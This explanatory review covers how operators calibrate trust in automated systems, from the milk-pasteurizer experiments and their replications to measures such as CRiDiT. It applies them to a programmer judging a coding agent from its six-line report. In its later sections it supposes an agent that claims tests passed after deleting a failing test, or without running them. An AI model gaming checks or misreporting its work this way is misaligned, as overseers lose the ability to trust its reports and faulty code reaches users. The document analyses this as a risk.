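# Calibrating operator trust in autonomous systems that report only summaries of their actions

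## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a system can do. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the early work concerned autopilots, ships' navigation and industrial control. Operators can miss errors if they trust a system too much, or discard good work if they trust it too little. Calibrating trust is harder when operators did not watch the system work and have only its summary to judge it by.

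Suppose a programmer leaves a coding agent (a program that edits and runs software on its own) to repair the refund system of an online shop. She returns four hours later to a six-line report. In it, the agent identifies the cause of the fault, lists the three files it changed, the test it added and the outdated library it replaced, and states that all 212 tests passed and that the code is ready for release. She saw none of this happen. She can release the code, inspect it first, or discard it and do the job herself.

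The programmer is the operator, the person who assigns work to a system, answers for it and decides whether to accept the result. The standard definition of trust in the field, from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The programmer is uncertain because she does not know whether the code works, and vulnerable because customers will complain to her if it doesn't. Trustworthiness is how well the system does what she trusts it to do. Reliance is her behavior, such as releasing the code unchecked.

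Much of the difficulty in measuring trust comes from the need to distinguish it from reliance. Lee and See borrow a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and factors such as workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill intervene between them. The programmer may release code she distrusts because the shop opens in ten minutes, or read every line of code she trusts because company rules require it. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, by contrast, defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Some writers reserve "trust" for parties who could betray us and speak only of "reliance" on objects.

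Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced the terms still used for the two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they attributed most often to false alarms. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. The crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The programmer would commit misuse if she released broken refund code based on the last line, and disuse if she rewrote four hours of sound work by hand.

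### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", is trust that falls short of them. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust hardly changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. An operator with high functional specificity trusts particular functions or modes to different degrees, while one with low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole system. When temporal specificity is high, trust changes with capability from moment to moment, and when it is low, trust reflects only the long-run average.

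An invented example shows why calibration alone is not enough. A coding agent handles 100 routine tasks and 40 unusual ones. It succeeds on 95% of the routine tasks and 60% of the unusual ones, or 119 of the 140 tasks (85%). In this example, trust is the operator's estimate of the chance that a given task succeeded.

| | Routine tasks (100) | Unusual tasks (40) | All tasks (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
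| Actual success | 95% | 60% | 85% |
| First operator's trust | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Second operator's trust | 95% | 60% | 85% |

Both operators are perfectly calibrated on average, but the first undertrusts the agent by 10 points on routine work and overtrusts it by 25 points on unusual work. These errors cancel only because the average weights them by how common each type of task is.

The difference matters when the operators decide what to check. Suppose a check takes one hour and finds any fault, and a missed fault wastes five hours. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of failure is above one in five. The first operator puts that chance at 15% for every task, so she checks nothing and loses 105 hours to 21 missed faults. The second checks only the 40 unusual tasks, which takes 40 hours, and loses 25 hours to five missed faults, for a total of 65. If a missed fault wastes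 ten hours instead, the threshold falls to one in ten. The first operator then checks everything, which takes 140 hours, while the second still checks only the unusual tasks and uses 90 hours in total. Because she puts every task's chance of success at 85%, the first operator checks too little in the first case and too much in the second.

Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration either. An operator who trusts the agent at 75% on routine tasks and 40% on unusual ones has the 35-point difference right but is 20 points too low on both. The second operator's advantage also depends on whether she can tell which kind of task she is looking at, and the six lines about the refund system don't indicate whether the fault is ordinary or strange. Her figures may also be out of date if the vendor changes the agent's underlying model overnight. That would be a failure of temporal specificity,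 which attention to task types can't fix.

### What trust rests on, and how the information arrives

Lee and See adopt a scheme in which operators base their trust on information about performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. The 212 passing tests and the agent's record over the past month are information about performance. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. The line naming the cause of the fault is information about process, since a wrong diagnosis would cast doubt on the repair even if the tests pass. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For example, an agent built to lay out web pages is a doubtful choice for payment code. Lee and See also include under purpose whether the trusted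 party has a motive to lie, a question taken from 1953 work on persuasion.

Other lists of attributes fit this scheme more or less neatly. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's "robustness" and "understandability", for example, correspond to performance and process. The scheme adds an account of how operators fill gaps in their knowledge. They infer a sound method from good results, and they infer how the system probably works from its known purpose. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when such inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes, and that trust resting on a single basis can be volatile. Trust built only on a run of successes may collapse at the first failure, because the operator has no other basis for interpreting it.

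The value of information to an operator depends on how it reaches her. Lee and See's diagram places a display between the automation and the operator's beliefs, and shows reputation and gossip reaching her from the surrounding organisation. For systems that work unattended, it helps to separate four channels. The first is direct observation, in which the operator watches the work or inspects the product, limited by her attention and by what she thinks to look at. The second is a designed display, such as a depth gauge or a progress panel. It shows quantities that engineers chose before the work began, so its form is the same whether the work goes well or badly. The third is an action log, in which software records each action as the system executes it. A log can run to thousands of entries, and it establishes that a command ran but not that running it was a good idea.

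A self-written report differs from all of these because the system under judgement chooses its content, order and wording. It can briefly convey performance ("all tests pass"), process ("the fault lay in the rounding step") and purpose, which is why operators want it. It also gives operators a second thing to trust, because an agent may repair code well and describe its repairs badly, or the reverse. In the vocabulary above, these are separate functions that call for separate levels of trust. If the agent in the invented example reports success on all 140 tasks, an operator cannot tell from the reports which 119 succeeded and which 21 failed. A log might show that the agent never ran the tests it reported as passing, but an operator who reads only the report would not know this.

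### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers most often measure trust by asking participants about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, identified thirty measures, sixteen of them self-report. The most frequently used self-report measure with a known source is a twelve-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which covers reliability, integrity, deception and harm. Researchers even more often use scales they made up for a single study, typically one question about how much the participant trusts the system.

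Later studies reviewed by Kohn and colleagues found the checklist less sensitive than some alternatives and biased towards positive answers, while home-made questions make results hard to compare. Newer instruments also have problems. Körber's nineteen-item Trust in Automation scale scores 62% on a list of guidelines for building scales, according to the HRI Scale Database entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). One of the failures is basic, since the reviewers judged that the final items do not capture the scale's own definition of trust. Any questionnaire given during a task also interrupts it, and one given at the end depends on memory.

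Trust can also be measured through behaviour, with acceptance taken as a sign of trust and checking as a sign of its absence. Operators do both in the normal course of their work, so neither has to be elicited separately. But reliance is distinct from trust, and other factors affect it. Kohn and colleagues point to evidence that busy people rely on automation because they have no spare capacity, that people rely on themselves more when the risk is high, and that under-stimulated operators may check because they have time. Checking also depends on how burdensome it is, which some experimenters set deliberately, for instance by imposing a 30-second time penalty for each verification. Ratings and behaviour both respond to changes in a system's reliability, but they do not correspond closely, so Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting both. If the programmer releases the refund code unread,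 an observer learns little about her trust without also knowing how long she had and how serious a mistake would be.

Measuring whether an operator accepted the right things requires separate counts for cases where the system was correct and cases where it was incorrect, which ratings and acceptance rates do not provide. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, distinguishes following correct advice, following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. Its main measure is whether the final decision was right, and the four counts show how each participant arrived at that score. Many studies report only this accuracy score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, found decision accuracy in 16 of the studies it selected, while 13 counted overreliance separately and 8 counted underreliance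 separately.

The 140 tasks illustrate this loss. An operator who accepts every result makes 21 errors, all of them faulty results accepted. A more suspicious operator accepts all the routine results, including 5 failures, and rejects 32 of the 40 unusual ones: the 16 that failed and 16 of the 24 that were fine. He also makes 21 errors. Both operators score 85%, but the first accepts all 21 faulty results, while the second accepts only 5 of them and rejects 16 good results. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that appropriate reliance requires both using good output and declining bad output, so success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

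These counts require a reliable way, independent of the operator and the system, to tell which results were correct. An experimenter has one because she set the tasks. In ordinary work, a wrongly rejected result usually goes undiscovered because nobody rechecks it, and a wrongly accepted one may be discovered months later or never.

### Why higher trust is not better calibration

Suppose a vendor rewrites its agent's reports in a warmer, more confident style, and operators' trust in its work on unusual tasks rises from 60% to 80%. If the agent still succeeds on 60% of those tasks, trust that was perfectly calibrated is now 20 points too high. The same rise would have improved calibration if trust had started at 40%, so a change in rated trust doesn't by itself show whether calibration got better or worse.

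Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) applied this reasoning when selecting studies for their survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They excluded any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but had no information on the system's ability, because nobody could then tell whether a rise in trust was appropriate. The survey covers 96 papers, selected from more than 1,000. They noticed that many healthcare papers aimed to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. They also class a good reputation or a humanlike manner as a source of unwarranted trust, because it changes the operator's opinion without changing the system's reliability.

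Even the 96 studies mostly measure calibration indirectly. The most common method compares trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and counts trust as calibrated if the more reliable system gets more of it. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this establishes only an order, since people may overtrust both systems or undertrust both. A second method correlates trust with reliability as reliability changes. This is closer to the definition, but correlation doesn't measure whether trust is too high or too low overall, so the operator who was 20 points too low on everything would get a perfect score. It also doesn't detect when people adjust their trust in the right direction but far too much.

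The third method measures how far people's behaviour departs from the best possible behaviour. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could inspect each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could calculate an ideal amount of delegation. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. The calculated ideal gives the measure a real zero point, but the method treats reliance as trust, and a participant who delegated 18 images may just have wanted less work. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers with a measure of this kind, and no field studies in the whole set.

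Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose to put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. In their planned experiment, players share a sorting task with a software agent that is always right but sorts only 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. Players decide what share of the work to hand over, and rate their trust in the agent after every 20 pieces. Each quantity would be a number with a true zero, so researchers could measure the mismatch between any two directly. The design requires the experimenters to fix the agent's capability in advance.

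### Measuring calibration while the work goes on

Outside the laboratory, capability has to be estimated too. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tried to do this during use. Its chatbot testbed keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for the user's trust, *H*, and one for the machine's trustworthiness, *M*. The software classes the user as overtrusting if *H* exceeds *M* by more than a set threshold, and as undertrusting if *M* exceeds *H* by more than the same threshold. The threshold was 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks, where the stakes seemed highest. Fifteen participants, five in each area, produced 144 recorded steps.

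The user's score, *H*, depends mostly on whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer, which carries about 85% of the weight. Four self-ratings (of confidence, reliability, predictability and how critical the task is) carry the rest. These inputs give an amount of belief *b*, an amount of uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*, and *H* = *b* + *a* × *u*. The machine's score, *M*, uses a method for combining evidence that can leave some weight undecided between "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", and splits the undecided weight evenly. The starting weights were 0.85 for trustworthy, 0 for untrustworthy and 0.15 undecided, so *M* started at 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925. A hidden observer, who also planted flaws in the chatbot's answers, then recorded good and bad events and graded their severity.

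In one legal session, a participant with no legal training began with trust (*H*) at 0.658, well below the machine's score (*M*) of 0.925. A planted flaw lowered *M* to 0.730. *H* then rose to 0.876 for the participant's own reasons, and a second flaw lowered *M* to 0.492, which left a gap of +0.384, the widest of the session. One step later, after the participant had seen and rated the flawed answer, *H* dropped to 0.650. Part of the apparent overtrust was therefore only delay, because the observer marks a flaw before the user can notice it.

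Across all sessions, the trust score did not change after 16 of 25 such degradations. *M* fell because an observer judged that the flaw mattered, but the participant may have seen the flaw and judged otherwise. The unchanged scores therefore do not establish that users miss most faults. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shows that the two estimates disagree, but not which is wrong.

The starting value of 0.925 causes a similar problem. It was the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, while the participants' opening scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. Every session therefore began in "undertrust", although the participants reported a fairly favourable attitude to the chatbot. The thresholds did not work as intended either. They flagged 103 of the 144 steps as needing some remedy, and the legal tasks triggered the fewest remedies despite having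 the strictest threshold, because the gaps there were smaller.

The remedies are just as hard to interpret. A standing warning to verify the output left the trust score unchanged on 21 of the 26 overtrust steps where it appeared alone. Corrections of the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the observer used them. However, the observer recorded each correction as good evidence, which automatically raised *M*, and the user's trust also rose on three of the six steps. This is a legitimate way to close the gap if the corrected answers were better, but the users had not become any better at judging the system.

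Ding and colleagues want the next version to use tasks in which users choose among options whose quality is known independently, so that picking the weaker option is clearly the user's mistake. The programmer with the six-line report has no such options and no hidden observer. If the only evidence for *M* is the agent's own report, then *H* − *M* compares her trust with that report, and a gap of zero may mean only that she believed it.

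## What leads operators to trust or distrust automation?

Most of what researchers know about why operators trust automation comes from studies of people who could watch it work. In the best-known experiments, students ran a simulated milk plant and rated their trust in its pump as they worked, answering questions based on theories of trust between people.

In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described trust between partners as predictability, dependability and faith, which develop in that order. Predictability comes from behaviour consistent enough for one partner to anticipate the other. Dependability follows once the couple have taken some risks together, as a person moves from judging separate acts to judging the partner's character. Faith is a feeling of security about situations the couple have never faced, where past behaviour can't show what the partner will do.

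Muir applied this to machines in papers published in 1987 and 1994. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) summarises her version. Predictability is how consistently the machine behaves, which lets the operator anticipate what it will do next. Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole, based on its record. Faith is the expectation that it will also cope with conditions in which the operator has never seen it work. A programmer whose coding agent has made sound repairs for a month has grounds to call it dependable. If she then asks it to move the shop's customer records to a new database, which it has never done for her, she needs something like faith. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order as trust in a partner, with faith last.

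She also took from the sociologist Bernard Barber the idea that trust is a set of expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that professionals will be technically competent, and that people with duties towards others will put those others' interests first, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility. A pump has no interests to set aside, so the questionnaire for the milk plant put responsibility in mechanical terms, as whether the pump did the job its designers meant it to do and maintained the system's volume. The faith question was whether the pump would cope with other states of the plant in the future. The responsibility and faith questions are both really about performance, which affects what the experiments can show.

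### Sheridan's seven attributes

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, drew up a different list in 1988 while writing about military command and control. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019), he restates the list and matches it to the six terms used in the milk-plant research: reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility. He regards the first five of his seven attributes as properties of the automation and the last two, familiarity and dependence, as attributes of the user.

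| Sheridan's attribute | Meaning | Nearest milk-plant term, according to Sheridan |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | The automation makes few errors | Not clearly stated |
| Usefulness | It does what matters most, for example in trading benefits against costs | Dependability |
| Robustness | It can handle variations of the task | Competence |
| Understandability | It reveals how and why it does what it does | Predictability |
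| Explication of intent | It tells the user what it will do next | Faith, in part |
| Familiarity | The user knows it from past experience | Faith and responsibility, in part |
| Dependence | The user depends on it, compared with other ways of doing the task | Responsibility, in part |

Both lists name reliability, but their other items match only loosely. Sheridan writes that both lists include predictability, but his own seven attributes don't name it. A few lines later he pairs predictability with understandability, because users who understand automation can predict it. That is often true, but predictability doesn't require understanding. If a pump always delivers 10% more than requested, an operator can easily predict its output without knowing why it does so. Understanding doesn't guarantee prediction either, since someone can understand how a roulette wheel works and still be unable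 to predict where the ball will land.

Dependability is also an imperfect match for usefulness. An agent that always tidies a program's layout is dependable, but it is of little use to a programmer who needs to fix a bug that sends refunds to the wrong customers. Competence and robustness differ too. The competence questions were about whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow, and a pump might do both only under normal conditions. Muir's faith question, about coping with other states of the plant, is closer to what Sheridan means by robustness.

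Dependence fits oddly in the list because it is close to reliance, which trust is supposed to help explain. Sheridan can include it because he defines trust as a propensity to use automation despite vulnerability, and he would measure it by stated intention or actual use. Explication of intent has no real counterpart among Muir's terms. Sheridan links it to faith, but none of the milk-plant questions covered whether the pump indicated to the operator what it was about to do. He concedes that the two sets of terms may not quite correspond.

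### The pasteurizer experiments

The simulated milk plant appears in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), which reports two experiments. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation, describes how it works. A pump sends raw milk from a main vat to a heater. A valve then directs milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat. Hotter milk is burnt and discarded, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible. She adjusts the heating by hand, but she can either type in the pump's flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller, which matches the flow to the incoming milk.

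The experimenters gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made it deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show a different flow from the one delivered. Each fault could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's version, a constant fault added 10% and a variable fault varied the value randomly around the correct one. After each run, participants rated the pump's competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and reliability over time, as well as their faith in it and their overall trust in it. They marked each rating on a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high".

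Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and watched it less, and they did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component of the same plant or to other systems.

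Operators may have had good reason to react to harmless faults. An operator who sees a reading fluctuate can't easily tell whether the gauge or the pump is faulty, and a small fault can be an early sign of a serious one. In the simulation, though, the experimenters decided in advance which faults each plant would have, so a harmless fault did not lead to a worse one.

The claim about faith came from a separate analysis, in which Muir and Moray checked at several points during training and the experiment which of the operators' ratings best predicted their overall trust. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. A plausible reason is that a newcomer has no record to judge the pump by, so her trust has to go beyond the evidence. The finding means that, early on, operators who rated the pump's future prospects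 higher also tended to rate their trust in it higher. It doesn't mean that they began with high trust or made a leap of faith. Jieun Lee's comparison gives the original sample as six male engineering students, and in a group that small one unusual person can change which rating is the best predictor.

### Does trust begin with faith?

The result became one of the most cited in the field and influenced later schemes such as performance, process and purpose. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan to test the result, then repeated it again with engineering students to check whether the participants' background explained the difference.

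| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee, original design | Jieun Lee, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 men from engineering | 12 men, 7 from engineering (9 analysed) | 6 women and 6 men from engineering (10 analysed) |
| Bonus | Yes | No | No |
| Training | At least 7 sessions and a score of 80% | 8 to 17 sessions and a score above 80% | Up to 7 free-choice sessions, or fewer on reaching 80% |
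| Runs on each version of the plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average score | 97 | 94 | 87 |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust, from early to late | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

In the repeat of the original design, dependability accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust at each of four points, while faith accounted for 26% to 69%. Lee and colleagues published what appears to be the same experiment in a journal in 2021. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* that lists the experiment as a failed replication, and it lists no others.

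*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments with a reprogrammed pasteurizer, one of them with engineering students. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at the start, but predictability and faith became important later. In the replications, trust did not begin with faith, but the results differ on what happened after that. The replications are not independent, because Jieun Lee is an author of both journal papers and the thesis's analysis of the engineering students draws partly on the work by Long and colleagues.

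The wording of the questions is another reason for caution. Participants rated dependability by answering "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and overall trust by answering "To what extent do you trust the pump?" These are nearly the same question, so it would be surprising if the answers differed much. The similar wording can't fully explain the result, because the original experiment used the questionnaire that Jieun Lee later adapted and still found faith in first place. But the Japanese participants answered a translation, in which the two questions may be more or less alike than they are in English.

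Other differences are just as hard to rule out. Jieun Lee suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in the 1980s, which would fit their heavier use of the automatic pump. Lee also could not recover all the original plant's settings, and used a starting flow of 20 litres a second, while a picture of the original screen shows 80. Students in Japan may also trust differently from students in Canada. One small original sample and a few small replications are not enough to show which of these differences mattered. The safest conclusion is that the order in which the bases of trust develop is unknown, and there is little support for the claim that it begins with faith.

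### What survives of the original

Muir and Moray's finding about competence held up little better than the one about faith. In Jieun Lee's repeat of the original design, responsibility accounted for 76% of the variation in trust and competence for 62%. Among the engineering students, the figures were 67% and 21%. These results appear to contradict Muir and Moray, but the responsibility and competence questions both concerned how well the pump performed. The responsibility questions asked whether it did its designed job and maintained the volume, while the competence questions asked whether it worked properly and delivered the requested flow. They differed mainly in whether the standard was the plant's needs or the operator's command.

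Whether competence or responsibility better predicts trust may depend on how much of the work an operator hands over. Of the nine operators, three ran the pump entirely by hand, and competence better predicted their trust. Responsibility was the better predictor for another three, who left the pump on automatic throughout. Someone who never sets a flow rate has little reason to care whether the pump follows her settings, and more reason to care whether the vat stays full. Three people in each group is too few to establish this.

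The finding about harmless faults holds up better. Averages from Jieun Lee's repeat of the original design show how the two kinds of fault compare:

| Fault | Change in average trust (out of 100) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Display scattered at random, compared with an honest display | −8 | −1 |
| Pump delivering 10% too much, compared with an exact pump | −4 | −4 |

The operators judged the pump partly by how steady its readings looked. An unsteady display hardly affected the amount of milk produced, but it reduced trust twice as much as a pump that wasted output by overdelivering. The display's effect on trust and the overdelivering pump's effect on the score were statistically significant, but the display's effect on the score and the pump's effect on trust were not. Among the engineering students, too, an unsteady display reduced overall trust, and faults in the pump's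 control had no clear effect on it.

Some evidence also suggests that distrust spreads from one function of a component to another. An unsteady display lowered the engineering students' trust in the pump's control from 80.8 to 69.0, although the display did not affect how the pump responded. Participants in the earlier Tsukuba experiment showed no such effect, possibly because they couldn't locate the fault. Nine of the twelve noticed that something was wrong but couldn't distinguish display errors from control errors. If such confusion is common, operators who seem to extend their distrust from one function to another may instead be unsure which function failed.

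The link between trust and use is weaker than the original study suggested. Jieun Lee found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and time on automatic in the repeat of the original design, and one of 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, among the engineering students. Even the higher correlation is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats 324 ratings as independent observations. They came from nine people who each gave 36, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

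### How trust falls and recovers after faults

An operator who sees a fault has to decide what to expect from the next run. Lee and Moray studied this in 1992, again with a pasteurization plant, and *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four such experiments from Lee's doctoral research. Both temporary and continuing faults affected trust gradually, over several trials.

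The delay can lead an operator to trust the pump too much or too little. When a continuing fault starts, her trust falls gradually, so it stays too high for a few trials. After a temporary fault passes, the pump works as well as before, but her trust stays too low until it recovers. Adjusting slowly does at least keep her from overreacting to a single unlucky run. How quickly she should adjust depends on whether faults in that system tend to persist.

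According to Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 study, trust was lowest when the fault first occurred and then began to recover even if the fault continued, though it did not return to its earlier level. Operators can learn to work around a consistent fault, so they may have come to trust the pump to do what it still could.

Research on driving has found fuller recoveries of trust. In a study by Kraus and colleagues (2019), which Jieun Lee cites, drivers' trust in an automated car grew during error-free driving. When the car asked them to take over because of a system failure, their trust dropped immediately but then rose again. One possible reason is that drivers learn from such a request that the system has reached a limit. The pasteurizer's operators got no such warning, so they had to detect the fault themselves and then decide whether it had gone.

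How fully trust recovers also seems to depend on the size and variability of the fault, where and when it occurs, and how much the operator knows about it. Early errors damage trust more, perhaps because the operator has seen few successful runs. In a driving-simulator experiment, Jieun Lee gave some drivers a detailed description of an automated car and others only a general one. The car then failed, either because it reached a known limit or because it malfunctioned. After a later drive without errors, the number of drivers who said they trusted the car rose in every group except the one that had received the general description and experienced a malfunction. The difference is suggestive, but only two drivers in that group had changed from trust to distrust after the malfunction.

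In all of these cases, trust recovered through further experience of the system working. An operator who rejects automation after one fault and does the job by hand no longer gets that experience, so undertrust can sustain itself. Overtrust can also sustain itself. Muir and Moray found, as did John Lee, that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, which makes them less likely to see the fault that would have corrected them.

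### Self-confidence as a competitor to trust

Whether an operator hands over a task depends on how good she thinks the automation is and how good she thinks she is herself, a comparison Lee and Moray studied in a 1994 paper. An operator tends to use the automatic controller when she has little confidence in her manual skills, and to work by hand when she has more confidence in herself than in the controller. The programmer might trust her agent equally with two equally difficult jobs, but give it the one in a programming language she barely knows and do the one in her best language herself.

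John Lee used a time-series model, which tracks changes from one trial to the next, to predict how much operators used three automatic controllers. The model included operators' trust, their self-confidence and their standing preference for manual or automatic control, and it accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. This is a strong result for behavioural research, but the figure combines all three factors, so it doesn't show how much trust alone explains. In a further experiment, the model also described operators' choices under different faults.

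The Tsukuba engineering students fit the pattern less well. In the 33 plant sessions where a student's trust in the pump exceeded their self-confidence, the pump was on automatic 31% of the time, and the student made 19 manual adjustments on average. In the 49 sessions where self-confidence was higher, the pump was on automatic 25% of the time, and the student made 45 manual adjustments on average. Both differences are in the expected direction, and the difference in manual adjustments is large. But in the eight sessions where the two ratings were equal, the pump was on automatic only 18% of the time, less than in either other group. Jieun Lee warns that individual habits may explain some of this, since only ten students produced all 90 sessions.

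Self-confidence may also explain why the men in the earlier Tsukuba experiment used the automatic pump so much more than the original participants. They said in interviews afterwards that they had found the task hard and expected the automatic controller to score better than they could. For some of the engineering students, reliance did not follow trust. They had used the automatic pump during training and switched to manual control when the experiment began. After failing repeatedly because they lacked the skill, they gave very low ratings of trust but went back to the automatic controller.

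### What operators bring with them

Operators have some level of trust in a system before they see it do anything. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed research on trust in automation published between 2002 and 2013 (101 papers covering 127 studies, according to Sheridan) and divided trust into three layers. As Jieun Lee describes them, dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as workload and risk, and internal ones, such as mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Part of it exists before the first use, from reputation or experience with similar products, and the rest changes as the operator sees how the system performs.

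The scheme helps explain why two operators can watch the same pump and trust it differently, but it is less helpful for predicting who will trust more. Jieun Lee cites earlier work in which women typically trusted automation less than men, but women in the driving-simulator experiment trusted it more, and the engineering students showed no difference between men and women. Findings on age also conflict. Younger drivers had a more favourable attitude to fully automated cars in one survey, but older drivers were more likely to adopt them in another study.

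A direct measure of attitude seems to work better than these broad categories. In one of his pasteurizer experiments, John Lee found that operators' standing preferences for manual or automatic control corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. So a person's disposition affected how she used a particular machine, at least in a small simulation.

What operators hear about a system before using it can also affect their trust. In an experiment that Jieun Lee summarises, Körber and colleagues (2018) gave drivers introductory information intended to raise or lower their trust in an automated driving system. Drivers encouraged to trust the system relied on it differently and paid less attention.

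### Which factors have experimental support?

The evidence is strongest that trust depends on the performance operators can see. When experimenters added faults or changed how often the automation was right, trust changed accordingly. Jieun Lee cites such results from a plant-monitoring task, a visual search task and a flight simulator, so the finding doesn't rest on the pasteurizer experiments alone. There is also direct evidence that trust depends on the display, from the pasteurizer experiments, and on introductory information, from research on driving.

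The evidence that predictability, dependability and faith lead to trust is weaker. In the pasteurizer experiments, the experimenters varied the faults and compared operators' ratings with each other. They didn't vary an operator's faith while keeping everything else the same. The results show which opinions go together, but not whether dependability causes trust. An operator may call the pump dependable because they already trust it. There is stronger evidence for self-confidence, which helped explain what operators did as well as how they answered. But John Lee measured self-confidence alongside trust, and trust may also affect self-confidence, since people who trust a controller may let their own skills fade.

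Nearly all this evidence comes from students, for whom mistakes had few consequences. Jieun Lee contrasts them with professional rail operators, who can't ignore minor errors, and cites a field study in which predictability was an important factor in the operators' trust. Perceived risk may therefore change which attributes of automation matter for trust.

Sheridan's list rests mostly on analysis. He calls his 2019 article a concept paper without empirical data and offers its claims as hypotheses for others to test. Other researchers' experiments amply support including reliability, but the list as a whole lacks such support. He doesn't rank the items because he thinks their importance depends entirely on context. For the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, statistical reliability is critical and almost nothing else matters. Someone who buys an espresso machine may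 return it because she can't work out how to use it, a failure of understandability, or because she dislikes the colour.

He also proposes six attributes adapted from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality. Under fairness, for example, he wants automation to tell the user when a request is beyond its capability, and to explain itself if, for her safety, it departs from what she appears to intend. He expects these attributes to matter more as automation becomes more intelligent and fewer users understand how it works.

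## What changes when the operator sees only reports?

When operators see only reports, their evidence about the system comes from the system itself. The students who ran the simulated milk plant could watch the flow readings while the pump worked, and could take over at any time. The programmer who left a coding agent to repair the refund system got six lines of text, which the agent wrote. She still wants to know whether the agent is predictable, dependable and understandable, and what it intends to do, but she has to judge all four from that text.

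### The four factors at second hand

An operator who watches a system judges its predictability by how it behaves when similar conditions recur. The programmer sees only that the agent's reports are similar. If every job ends with "all tests passed, ready for release", she can predict the next report almost perfectly, and may feel that she can predict the agent. Yet the agent may have got the tests to pass one week by correcting a rounding error and the next by deleting the test that exposed one. She can also mistake steady work for erratic work if the vendor changes the agent's writing style. Summaries also hide variation that observers use to judge a system. The students in Jieun Lee's experiments trusted the pump less when its display fluctuated, and a one-line average would have hidden the fluctuation, whether or not it was harmless.

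An operator judges a system's dependability by its record. If she watches the system work, that record is made up of outcomes she has seen, including, if she has watched long enough, some from days when something was at stake. The programmer, who sees only reports, has a record of the system's claims. Forty success reports feel like forty successes, particularly if nobody has complained, but customers may be silent because they haven't noticed anything. If the programmer then discovers that one report was false, she can't tell which of the other 39 were true, whereas an observer would still have 39 successes she had seen for herself.

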